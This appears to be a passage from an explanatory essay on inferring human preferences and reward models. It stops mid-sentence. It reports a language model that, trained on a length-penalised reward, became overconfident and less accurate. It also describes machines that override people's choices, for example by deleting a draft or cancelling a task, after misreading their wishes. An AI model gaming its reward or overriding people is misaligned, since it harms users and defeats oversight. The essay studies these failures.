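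Uncertainty and flattery had larger effects. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model got right, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and were tested mostly on questions with a definite answer, so the rates may differ for the reward models that large companies train for their own use.

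Some of these biases have a simple repair. Fein and colleagues found a direction in a network's internal activity that distinguishes long answers from short ones, and removed the component along that direction before the network computed its score. The repair also worked on unfamiliar requests from RewardBench 2, which covers a much wider range than school mathematics. There it reduced the correlation between length and reward in the oldest model from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models hardly changed (70.1% to 69.3%). The same method failed for flattery because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses.

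A repair that succeeds on test data can still fail once a language model optimises the repaired reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the score of a leading reward model minus a penalty for length. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, one of which was zero. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words). But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt make answers longer, and the reward model already gave higher scores to answers without them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who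 checked only that and length would have considered the repair a success.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that better test questions alone cannot solve this problem. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, repair and test data, and differ only in the language model at the start of training. Every possible score on the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward. After optimisation, the repair succeeds cleanly in one case and succeeds but introduces a new bias in another. It does harm in the other two, by shifting the bias to another feature in one and overcorrecting in the other.

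To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to compare answers from language models optimised with and without the repair, and measure features besides the one the repair targets. None of the 30 published studies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of this evidence. Even this check covers only the features the developer chooses to measure. In the TriviaQA experiment, someone who measured length, flattery and accuracy, but not confidence, would have seen accuracy fall but missed that the bias had moved to confidence.

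## Can behaviour alone separate wishes from mistakes?

If raters consistently prefer confident answers, a developer still has to decide whether the raters want confidence or mistake it for accuracy. More comparisons would confirm the preference without settling that question. Christiano isolates this difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Suppose we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. It is "easy" because it leaves out every practical obstacle, such as scarce data, yet Christiano considers it wide open.

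*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would say that she underestimated the work. But an algorithm that attributes her behaviour to a bias towards short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

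### Why the model of mistakes matters most

To do better than the student, a machine needs a model of her mistakes to identify which rows of the table to depart from. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" of inverse reinforcement learning.

Predictive accuracy, which researchers usually use to choose between models, can't separate wishes from mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of the student predicts that she will miss the deadline, and a machine guided by accuracy alone would miss it too. Her late nights may be a mistake in one model and a pleasure in another, but if both models predict the same nights, they get the same score.

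Christiano doubts that a better understanding of the brain would let us separate wishes from mistakes. Our decisions come from a messy combination of processes that evolution shaped, and the most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which is not the answer we want. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, so he is interested in what we would still need to know once we had them.

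### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into mathematics. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if

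$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose Anna sets an alarm every evening for six the next morning, then switches it off when it rings and goes back to sleep. Most people would say she wants to get up early but gives in to the comfort of her bed. In that explanation, the reward function $R$ rewards getting up at six, and the planner $p$ plans sensibly in the evening and badly in the morning.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function $R$ and policy $\pi$, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$. Anna might want to get up early, sleep late or become a trapeze artist, and some planner would produce exactly her behaviour from each of these wishes.

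Treating all planners as equally likely doesn't solve the problem either. Anna has two options in the evening and two in the morning, so there are four possible policies. For each reward function in any finite list of candidates, exactly a quarter of all possible planners turn it into her actual policy. Her behaviour is therefore equally probable under every candidate, so observing it gives us no evidence about which one is right.

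When the behavioural model is known, the reward function is ambiguous only up to changes such as potential shaping, and observing the agent in more environments can remove some of that ambiguity. If the model is unknown, any reward function can fit the behaviour. More environments don't necessarily help, because a planner that ignores the reward function can ignore it in all of them.

The possible damage is correspondingly large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved for agents with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy $\pi$ a machine follows,

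$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \ge \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

where $\text{Reg}$ is the regret. In words, some reward function makes the machine's regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible, and we have just seen that no reward function can be ruled out.

A machine that can't tell a reward function from its exact reverse can't guarantee a regret below half the maximum. Suppose that returns run from −10 to 10 under the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, so the maximum regret is 20. A policy that earns 4 then has a regret of 6. If the true reward function is the reverse, the same policy earns −4 and has a regret of 14. The two regrets always add up to 20, so one of them is at least 10. The machine could hedge with a policy that earns 0 either way, which has a regret of 10 in both cases, but it can't guarantee a lower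 regret.

### Explanations that fit and help nobody

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behaviour. The table applies them to Anna and adds the sensible explanation and its reverse.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What a machine maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 for getting up at six | Plans well in the evening, gives in to comfort in the morning | Help her get up |
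| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Sets the alarm and switches it off, whatever the reward | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for setting the alarm, 1 for switching it off | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Preserve her routine |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for setting the alarm, −1 for switching it off | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Prevent both actions |
| Reversed sensible | −1 for getting up at six | The sensible planner, applied to the reward with its sign changed | Keep her in bed |

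The last row fits the behaviour because its two reversals cancel. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then $-p(-R) = p(R)$. All five explanations make the same predictions for the evenings and the mornings.

The degenerate explanations look contrived, and the usual way to get rid of contrived explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument runs as follows:

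1. Take the simplest pair that fits Anna's behaviour, and suppose that its program is a million bits long.
2. One more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns it into a program for her policy.
3. A few further instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent one, they wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input and add a reward function that is zero everywhere.
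4. If all these additions take 100 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, so it is among the simplest pairs that fit.

The reversed explanation needs only two changes of sign, so it is about as simple as the sensible one.

Counting running time as well as length doesn't change much. The greedy planner is slow because it runs the policy once for every available action, but the indifferent planner takes no longer than the policy itself. Another proposal would require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

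### How strong is the argument from simplicity?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. In some languages, the single symbol 0 could stand for the sensible explanation of Anna, while every other explanation is enormously long. Switching between two given languages changes complexities by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above are short, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This gap is smaller than it seems, because choosing a language for favouring the sensible explanation requires already knowing which explanation that is.

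The choice of language matters most for the reversed explanation. Under the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so even ten bits for the changes of sign would make the reversed explanation about a thousand times less likely. But in a language whose basic search instruction finds the smallest value instead of the largest, the reversed explanation could be shorter. It would be strange for such a convention to determine whether a machine wakes Anna or keeps her in bed.

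The same arithmetic shows that the argument needs a further step. If the sensible pair were itself the simplest, the degenerate pairs would be 100 bits longer and therefore negligible. Armstrong and Mindermann have to show that the sensible pair is a good deal more complex than the simplest one, and here they offer a conjecture instead of a proof. They give three reasons for it:

- A sensible explanation has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate explanations contain no such detail.
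- People disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour in a 1984 study. In an earlier study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them.
- After thousands of years of thought about human rationality, nobody has found a simple procedure that separates aims from errors.

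None of this proves the conjecture. Anna's behaviour is complex, so the sensible explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest one that produces it. If her brain contains something like a goal and a fallible planner, the shortest program for her policy might have the same two parts. The degenerate pairs would then be longer, because they contain that program. Christiano's picture of the brain as many interacting processes makes this unlikely, but Armstrong and Mindermann do not exclude it.

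A comparison with physics also counts against the conjecture. We could describe the history of the universe by an initial state and a set of laws, or by an empty initial state and one "law" that lists everything that happens. The second description is as degenerate as the indifferent planner, yet most scientists trust simplicity to find good laws. Armstrong points out in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that if two physical theories make identical predictions for all possible data, it doesn't matter in practice which one a physicist uses, whereas it matters a great deal which explanation of Anna a machine uses. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he also argues that we ascribe preferences to people in order to satisfy them, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" ascribes beliefs and desires in order to predict what someone will do. These differences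 explain why predictive success is not enough, but they don't show that the sensible explanation is complex. The theorem about compatibility is well established, but the claim that simplicity favours the wrong explanations remains plausible but unproved.

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption. The comparison fits only in part, because "Anna wants to get up early" sounds like a claim about what is, just as a description of her behaviour does. But calling her morning choice a mistake and her evening plan her real wish applies a standard for how she ought to choose, and a machine that acts for her needs such a standard. Someone else might say that the evening plan is the mistake, because it is too ambitious, and that she is sensible to drop it at six o'clock.

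### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It cannot get these from observing behaviour alone. Rohin Shah, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, mentions one candidate, writing down a specific model of the mistakes people make.

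Wrong assumptions about how rational people are can do harm. If a machine treats every action as a wish, it will infer that people like whatever manipulative advertising makes them buy. Treating all their actions as mistakes gives it an incentive to take decisions away from them, because it predicts that its own choices would be better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is not fully rational, a machine maximising her inferred reward gains by overriding her whenever it can.

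People seem to have workable assumptions already. We constantly judge that a friend has made a mistake, and other friends often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation. A machine could try to learn these assumptions from our judgements of one another. But it would also inherit the disagreements between cultures and between individuals, and even the order of the questions can change how we judge our own values.

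In *New year, new research agenda post*, Charlie Steiner proposes including people's preferences about how they want to be modelled. Anna might prefer that a machine give more weight to her evening plans than to her morning reluctance. That would settle her case, but the machine also has to learn this preference from her, and it needs some initial assumption to tell whether she is right about herself.

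### Learning the biases from data

Perhaps a neural network can learn human biases even if nobody can list them all. Shah and colleagues tested this in simulation. Their demonstrators moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. Of the other five, one looked only a few steps ahead, one overestimated the chance that a move would go as planned, one underestimated it, and two were tempted by nearby rewards, though only one of them foresaw the temptation. Each of the six also had a noisy version that made Boltzmann-style errors.

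The planner was a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once it has learned how a demonstrator plans, one can run it backwards by adjusting the reward function until its output matches the observed behaviour. To avoid the impossibility result, the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in all similar grids, and then added one of two further assumptions:

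1. **Some rewards are known.** The network learned the demonstrator's planning from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.
2. **The demonstrator is close to optimal.** The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusted its planning and the inferred rewards together to fit 8,000 biased policies.

Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward function and measured the true reward this earned as a percentage of the maximum. The first method averaged 89.5% over all twelve demonstrators, and the second averaged 86.4%. With the same network, assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 79.7% and assuming optimality earned 67.0%.

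The researchers also measured how well each combination of planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's moves in new grids, where the walls had changed but the rewards had not. The results for the optimal demonstrator bear directly on Christiano's point about accuracy:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning formula instead of a network | 25.7% | 98.1% |
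| Network that assumes optimality | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Network that starts near optimality, then adapts | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| The same, without the start near optimality | 72.4% | 2.6% |

A researcher who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the only one that failed. Its reward function was almost worthless because the method did not assume that the demonstrator is fairly competent. The worst predictor produced the best reward function. Low accuracy is partly unavoidable, because several moves are often equally good.

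Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is smaller than the loss from planning with an imprecise network. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. With those demonstrators, the exact formula, which ignores systematic bias, earned 96% on average and the network trained on known rewards earned 87%. With noisy demonstrators, the formula earned 48% and the network 92%.

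Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, dropped the planner and trained a network on pairs of behaviour and known reward to map behaviour directly to reward. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator. It also worked when the behaviour was not an attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations consisted only of reaching towards the goal. Agents trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for agents trained on the true reward, while the imitation methods made no progress.

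This method works even when the demonstrator is always wrong, provided his errors are consistent. If he always reaches for the mirror image of the goal, the network learns to reverse the reflection. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the best estimate that the behaviour allows. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method also uses known rewards, which provide information that behaviour alone does not.

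Those known rewards are hard to obtain for people. The robot experiments used up to 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, all taken from a simulator. Researchers can give volunteers a goal in a laboratory and record their errors, but the method requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks. Researchers who watch someone steer a dot through a maze may learn little about the mistakes she makes when choosing a career, and nobody has a list of correct career choices.

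### Intervening, asking and looking inside

Another reply is to collect better evidence. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a cook has two recipes that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, but she wrongly regards half of her successes as failures. She experiences success rates of 30% and 20%, so she chooses exactly like an unbiased cook whose recipes really succeed that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of watching can distinguish two such cooks, and in their simulations trained classifiers did no better than chance.

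Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make an option fail on purpose. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, but a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it, because she reinterprets failures as successes when she already believes in the option. They tested only simulated users, and 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. They add that 16 consecutive failures would drive real users away, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. The test can also miss a fixed bias like the cook's, because a forced failure looks the same to her as to her unbiased double.

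Intervention doesn't get around the general theorem either, because Christiano's table already includes how a person would respond to any interference. The experiment succeeds because the observer considers only two types of user, one unbiased and one with a particular bias, and that restriction is itself a normative assumption. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on a similar restriction. It estimates a language model's preferences in a repeated game along with a fixed set of flaws, such as random lapses, a habit of repeating moves and planning only one step ahead. A flaw outside that set could be counted as a preference.

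Asking people directly also requires assumptions about them. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) requests new demonstrations in which the person attends to features she seems to have neglected. The method assumes that her wishes were the same both times and only her attention changed. That is often reasonable, but someone who never cared about a feature may also start attending to it out of politeness. Speech is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires an assumption about when people describe their wishes accurately. For example, someone may say that she wants to get up at six because she thinks a disciplined person would.

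Two people can arrive at identical behaviour by different processes, so evidence about what happens inside their heads can distinguish them when their behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if he had the one hand that beats it. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These aims have exactly opposite reward functions. If we could read Alice's thought process, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad.

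To use such evidence, we would have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner. Brain activity has no labels like the variable names in a computer program, and even those names could be misleading.

### Where the assumption is easy to make

Christiano accepts that the problem has a good enough solution in narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of errors is roughly right. He gives the example of driving from one place to another. The method still relies on the normative assumption that drivers mostly know what they are doing, but few people would dispute that, and hardly anyone would think a driver who scraped a garage wall wanted to.

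He doubts that the approach can work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. Suppose that many residents of a city choose large houses an hour's drive from work. They may value space more than time, or they may have misjudged how much they would hate the drive. A planning system based on the first explanation would build more roads, and one based on the second would build flats near the offices. The residents themselves may disagree about which explanation is right.

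## How wrong is the inferred reward when the model of the person is slightly wrong?

Any behavioural model that an IRL algorithm assumes will be somewhat false, a mismatch researchers call misspecification. Even for driving, where a simple model of errors is roughly right, nobody has an exact one. Better psychology will steadily improve IRL if a small mismatch causes only a small error in the inferred reward. But if a small mismatch can ruin the result, no model that anyone is likely to build will be good enough.

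Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways to misjudge a person, such as assuming she has options she lacks. If a commuter takes the stairs because the lift is broken, an observer who thinks the lift works will infer that she likes stairs. An observer who wrongly thinks the lift is broken learns nothing from her choice but isn't misled by it. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman and colleagues found that some kinds of errors about a person's options do no harm on average, while others are extremely harmful.

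An algorithm can also be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. If she keeps forgetting her passwords and the algorithm assumes she remembers them, it may infer that she enjoys resetting them.

Long-term plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal and mispredicts two days, it scores lower than the model that misses the goal. Computer logs make this worse, because they may show that a student read her course notes but not that she sat the exam or got an internship afterwards.

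### Alice puts off a task

Steinhardt and Evans worked through one bias in detail. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, for an immediate reward of −1, or relaxes, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth, and the observer tries to infer $R$.

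A perfectly rational Alice would never behave like this. She would do the task on day 1 if $R$ is clearly above 1, because the task is worth doing and the penalty makes that the best day, and she would never do it if $R$ is below 1. Exponential discounting doesn't change this, because postponing the whole task by a day multiplies its value by $\gamma$, so she would still do a worthwhile task on day 1.

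Hyperbolic discounting can explain the delay. It gives a reward $t$ days away the weight $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. With $k = 1$, tomorrow counts for a half and the day after for a third. Suppose $R$ is 2.5 and arrives the day after the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty, Alice compares

$$\text{work today: } -1 + \tfrac{2.5}{2} = 0.25 \qquad \text{work tomorrow: } -\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2.5}{3} \approx 0.33$$

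and decides to work tomorrow. The next morning she makes the same comparison and puts the task off again. On day 9 she can no longer postpone it, and 0.25 is better than nothing, so she works.

A simplified calculation shows what an observer would infer each day. Suppose that Alice is equally likely to care about the task ($R = 2.5$) or not ($R = 0.5$). In the "noisy optimal" model, she is also equally likely to be precise, always taking the best action, or erratic, tossing a coin every day. The "possibly discounting" model is the same, except that a precise Alice has a 50% chance of discounting hyperbolically. The table gives the probability that she doesn't care.

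| Alice's behaviour so far | Noisy optimal | Possibly discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Relaxed on day 1 | 75% | 60% |
| Relaxed for 3 days | 90% | 64% |
| Relaxed for 6 days | 98% | 66% |
| Relaxed for 8 days | 99.6% | 67% |
| Worked on day 9 | 50% | 0.4% |

Under the noisy optimal model, a precise Alice who cares would have worked on day 1. Once she relaxes that day, she can care only if she is erratic, and that becomes less likely with every day she relaxes. When she works on day 9, the observer must also rule out a precise Alice who doesn't care. Only an erratic Alice remains, and her choices are coin tosses that contain no information about $R$, so the probability that she cares returns to 50%. The possibly discounting model allows from the start for an Alice who cares but procrastinates, and her working on day 9 confirms that explanation.

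Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with many possible values of $R$ and found the same pattern. After six days the noisy optimal model assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring, and after nine days its average estimate of $R$ was barely higher than at the start. The model that allowed for discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring. A machine that used the noisy optimal model on day 7 might well have cancelled the task for her.

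### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors each of the three standard behavioural models can tolerate. They assumed unlimited data and asked when the inferred reward function would still rank all policies as the true one does, or at least have the same optimal policies.

| Assumed model | Ranks all policies correctly | Has the right optimal policies |
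|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | If only $\beta$ is wrong | If the person takes every action sometimes, and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | If only the entropy weight $\alpha$ is wrong | No simple condition known |
| Optimality | Never, if the model is wrong at all | Never, if the model is wrong at all |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust of the three. A driver's mistakes don't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as he chooses the best action more often than any other. But Alice violates even this condition, because on each of the first eight days she relaxes when the best action is to work.

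All the entries in the table assume that the observer knows the person's discount factor and the dynamics she has in mind. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about either, none of the standard models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred and the true reward, and at 0.5 the two functions are nearly unrelated.

The cause is the same as when the environment changes. Suppose someone in the corridor has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91 and infers a shaped reward with a potential of 5,000 in B. This reward explains her walk to G perfectly at 0.91. At 0.9, entering B and staying there forever is worth 500, while continuing to G is worth only about 51. A planner that also uses 0.91 will still reach G, because the errors cancel. But anyone who combines the inferred reward with her true discount factor to work out what she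 wants will conclude that she wants to stay in B. Errors about the dynamics have a similar effect, except that they move large rewards between the outcomes of an action instead of between steps.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for entering G produce almost identical Boltzmann-rational behaviour, so a slight change in the record can reverse the inference. The problem remains even when the model is right, because an observer has to estimate the person's policy from a limited sample. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that few people are likely to have a reward function so close to zero. But excluding small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same large shaping term to both functions makes them large without changing the difference between them.

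These are again worst cases, but they rule out any general promise that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

### People who change their minds

The obvious remedy for Alice's case is to put hyperbolic discounting into the model. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines how much this helps. Exponential discounting is the only kind under which a person's preferences never change just because time has passed. With any other kind, the observer also has to know how she deals with such changes.

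Their example is a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, and each step takes one unit of time. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and she would rather go home. A "resolute" person joins and exercises as planned. A "naive" one joins and then goes home, while a "sophisticated" one foresees this and never joins.

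Skalse and Abate built a Boltzmann-style model for each type and studied tasks that always end after a limited number of steps. They prove that even with the right model and unlimited data, a person's behaviour is generally too ambiguous to infer from it what she would do if she discounted exponentially. In almost every such environment, and for every true reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting.

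In the gym example, suppose the naive person's rewards were instead 1 for buying the membership, −2 for exercising and 2 for the benefits. Joining would still be worth 1 at the outset, and exercising would still be worth −1 once she had joined, so a noisy naive person with these rewards would behave exactly like the original one. But with exponential discounting and a factor of 0.9, the original person should join and exercise, while this one should join and go home. The original person wants to get fit but fails to follow through, and the other just likes having a membership. An adviser can't tell from their behavior which of them would be grateful for encouragement to exercise.

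### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they begin with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recordings, they can construct a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but leads the algorithm to infer a badly wrong reward. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings, a pattern they consider unlikely in practice.

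They then prove a guarantee under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed one. Then

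$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average KL divergence between the real and the assumed policy over the states the person visits, and $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving this divergence halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

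Hong and colleagues also bound this divergence for people who misjudge the dynamics or discount too steeply. The bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but they can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is 4.4. For comparison, someone who chooses by tossing a coin has a divergence of 1.6 from a model that expects one of the two actions 99% of the time.

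In Hong and colleagues' experiments, however, no small mismatch between the model and the person caused a large error in the inferred reward. They simulated people who underestimated the randomness of a grid world or cared too little about the future. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved.

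Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the error by the plain distance between parameters, which can be small even when two reward functions have opposite effects. They also object that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward function, when there are usually many, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where log-concavity fails, and they warn that relying on the bound there could be catastrophic.

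Much of the disagreement comes from how much the algorithm has to learn. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, it had to learn only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. By adjusting only this number, it could not add thousands to the reward for one step and subtract thousands from the next. Restricting the reward function to a few meaningful parameters therefore protects against the worst cases, if the person's real goal fits the restricted form.

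### How much the type of bias matters

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of imperfect planner to compare their biases in one framework. These included people who are short-sighted, too optimistic, or convinced that they control chance events.

When the algorithm treated these planners as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. The Boltzmann model infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

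In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better when it assumed the wrong one of two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount factor or a fixed planning horizon. This suggests identifying the main bias before measuring it precisely.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the algorithm models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, the algorithm had to infer a merging driver's reward function from four candidates. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so watching him reduced the algorithm's uncertainty only from 1.386 to 1.383. A driver who planned three steps ahead tried to overtake if he cared enough about speed and merged otherwise. Watching him reduced the uncertainty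 to 0.690, about as much as ruling out two of the four functions.

### Mistaking a person's picture of the task

People also plan using a simplified mental picture of the task, called a construal, which can leave out things in plain view. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane because she hasn't noticed it. An observer who assumes she sees the street as it is might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

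One experiment tested whether people take into account how others construe a task when judging their goals. Participants watched simulated walkers in mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks. Some blocks had light-blue notches that a walker could pass through, but only some walkers knew this. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but didn't know she could pass through the notches. She could reach pink in one of three mazes and went to yellow in the other two.

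After seeing a walker's three routes, each of the 100 participants judged which goal the walker preferred and whether she knew about the notches. In the hardest case, 70% correctly said she preferred pink, and in the three easier cases 98% or 99% were right. A standard IRL model, which assumed that every walker understood the notches, inferred with high confidence that the walker in the hardest case preferred yellow. A model that inferred the reward and the construal together got pink. Its inferences correlated with the participants' judgements at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the standard model, although each correlation is based on only four cases.

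The participants had a good deal of help. The instructions, which Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) reproduce in an earlier version of the paper, explained that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their favourite colour if they thought they could reach it. The joint model likewise had to consider only two construals, one of which was correct. An observer in everyday life has no such list. Rane and colleagues mention people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. A welfare office that sees only that they haven't applied would record them as uninterested unless it thought of that possibility.

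## Does a learned reward describe ends or means?

People often choose things they dislike for the sake of what follows, so an observer can misread a person's choice even when he knows exactly what options she had and what she believed about them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a diner who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

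A terminal goal is something a person wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is something she wants for what it leads to. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) points out that a chess player protects her queen only because it helps her win. Her true reward function gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, whether or not she still has her queen. But a position with the queen has a higher value because it makes a win more likely. A learned reward conflates reward and value if it scores a state highly because good things tend to follow it.

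### How a little value spoils the reward

Marklund and colleagues study rewards that depend only on the state. They rate a policy by its average reward per step over a very long run, instead of by a discounted total. The value $V_*(s)$ is then the extra reward, beyond that long-run average, that an optimal agent collects because it starts in state $s$. A learned reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with value if

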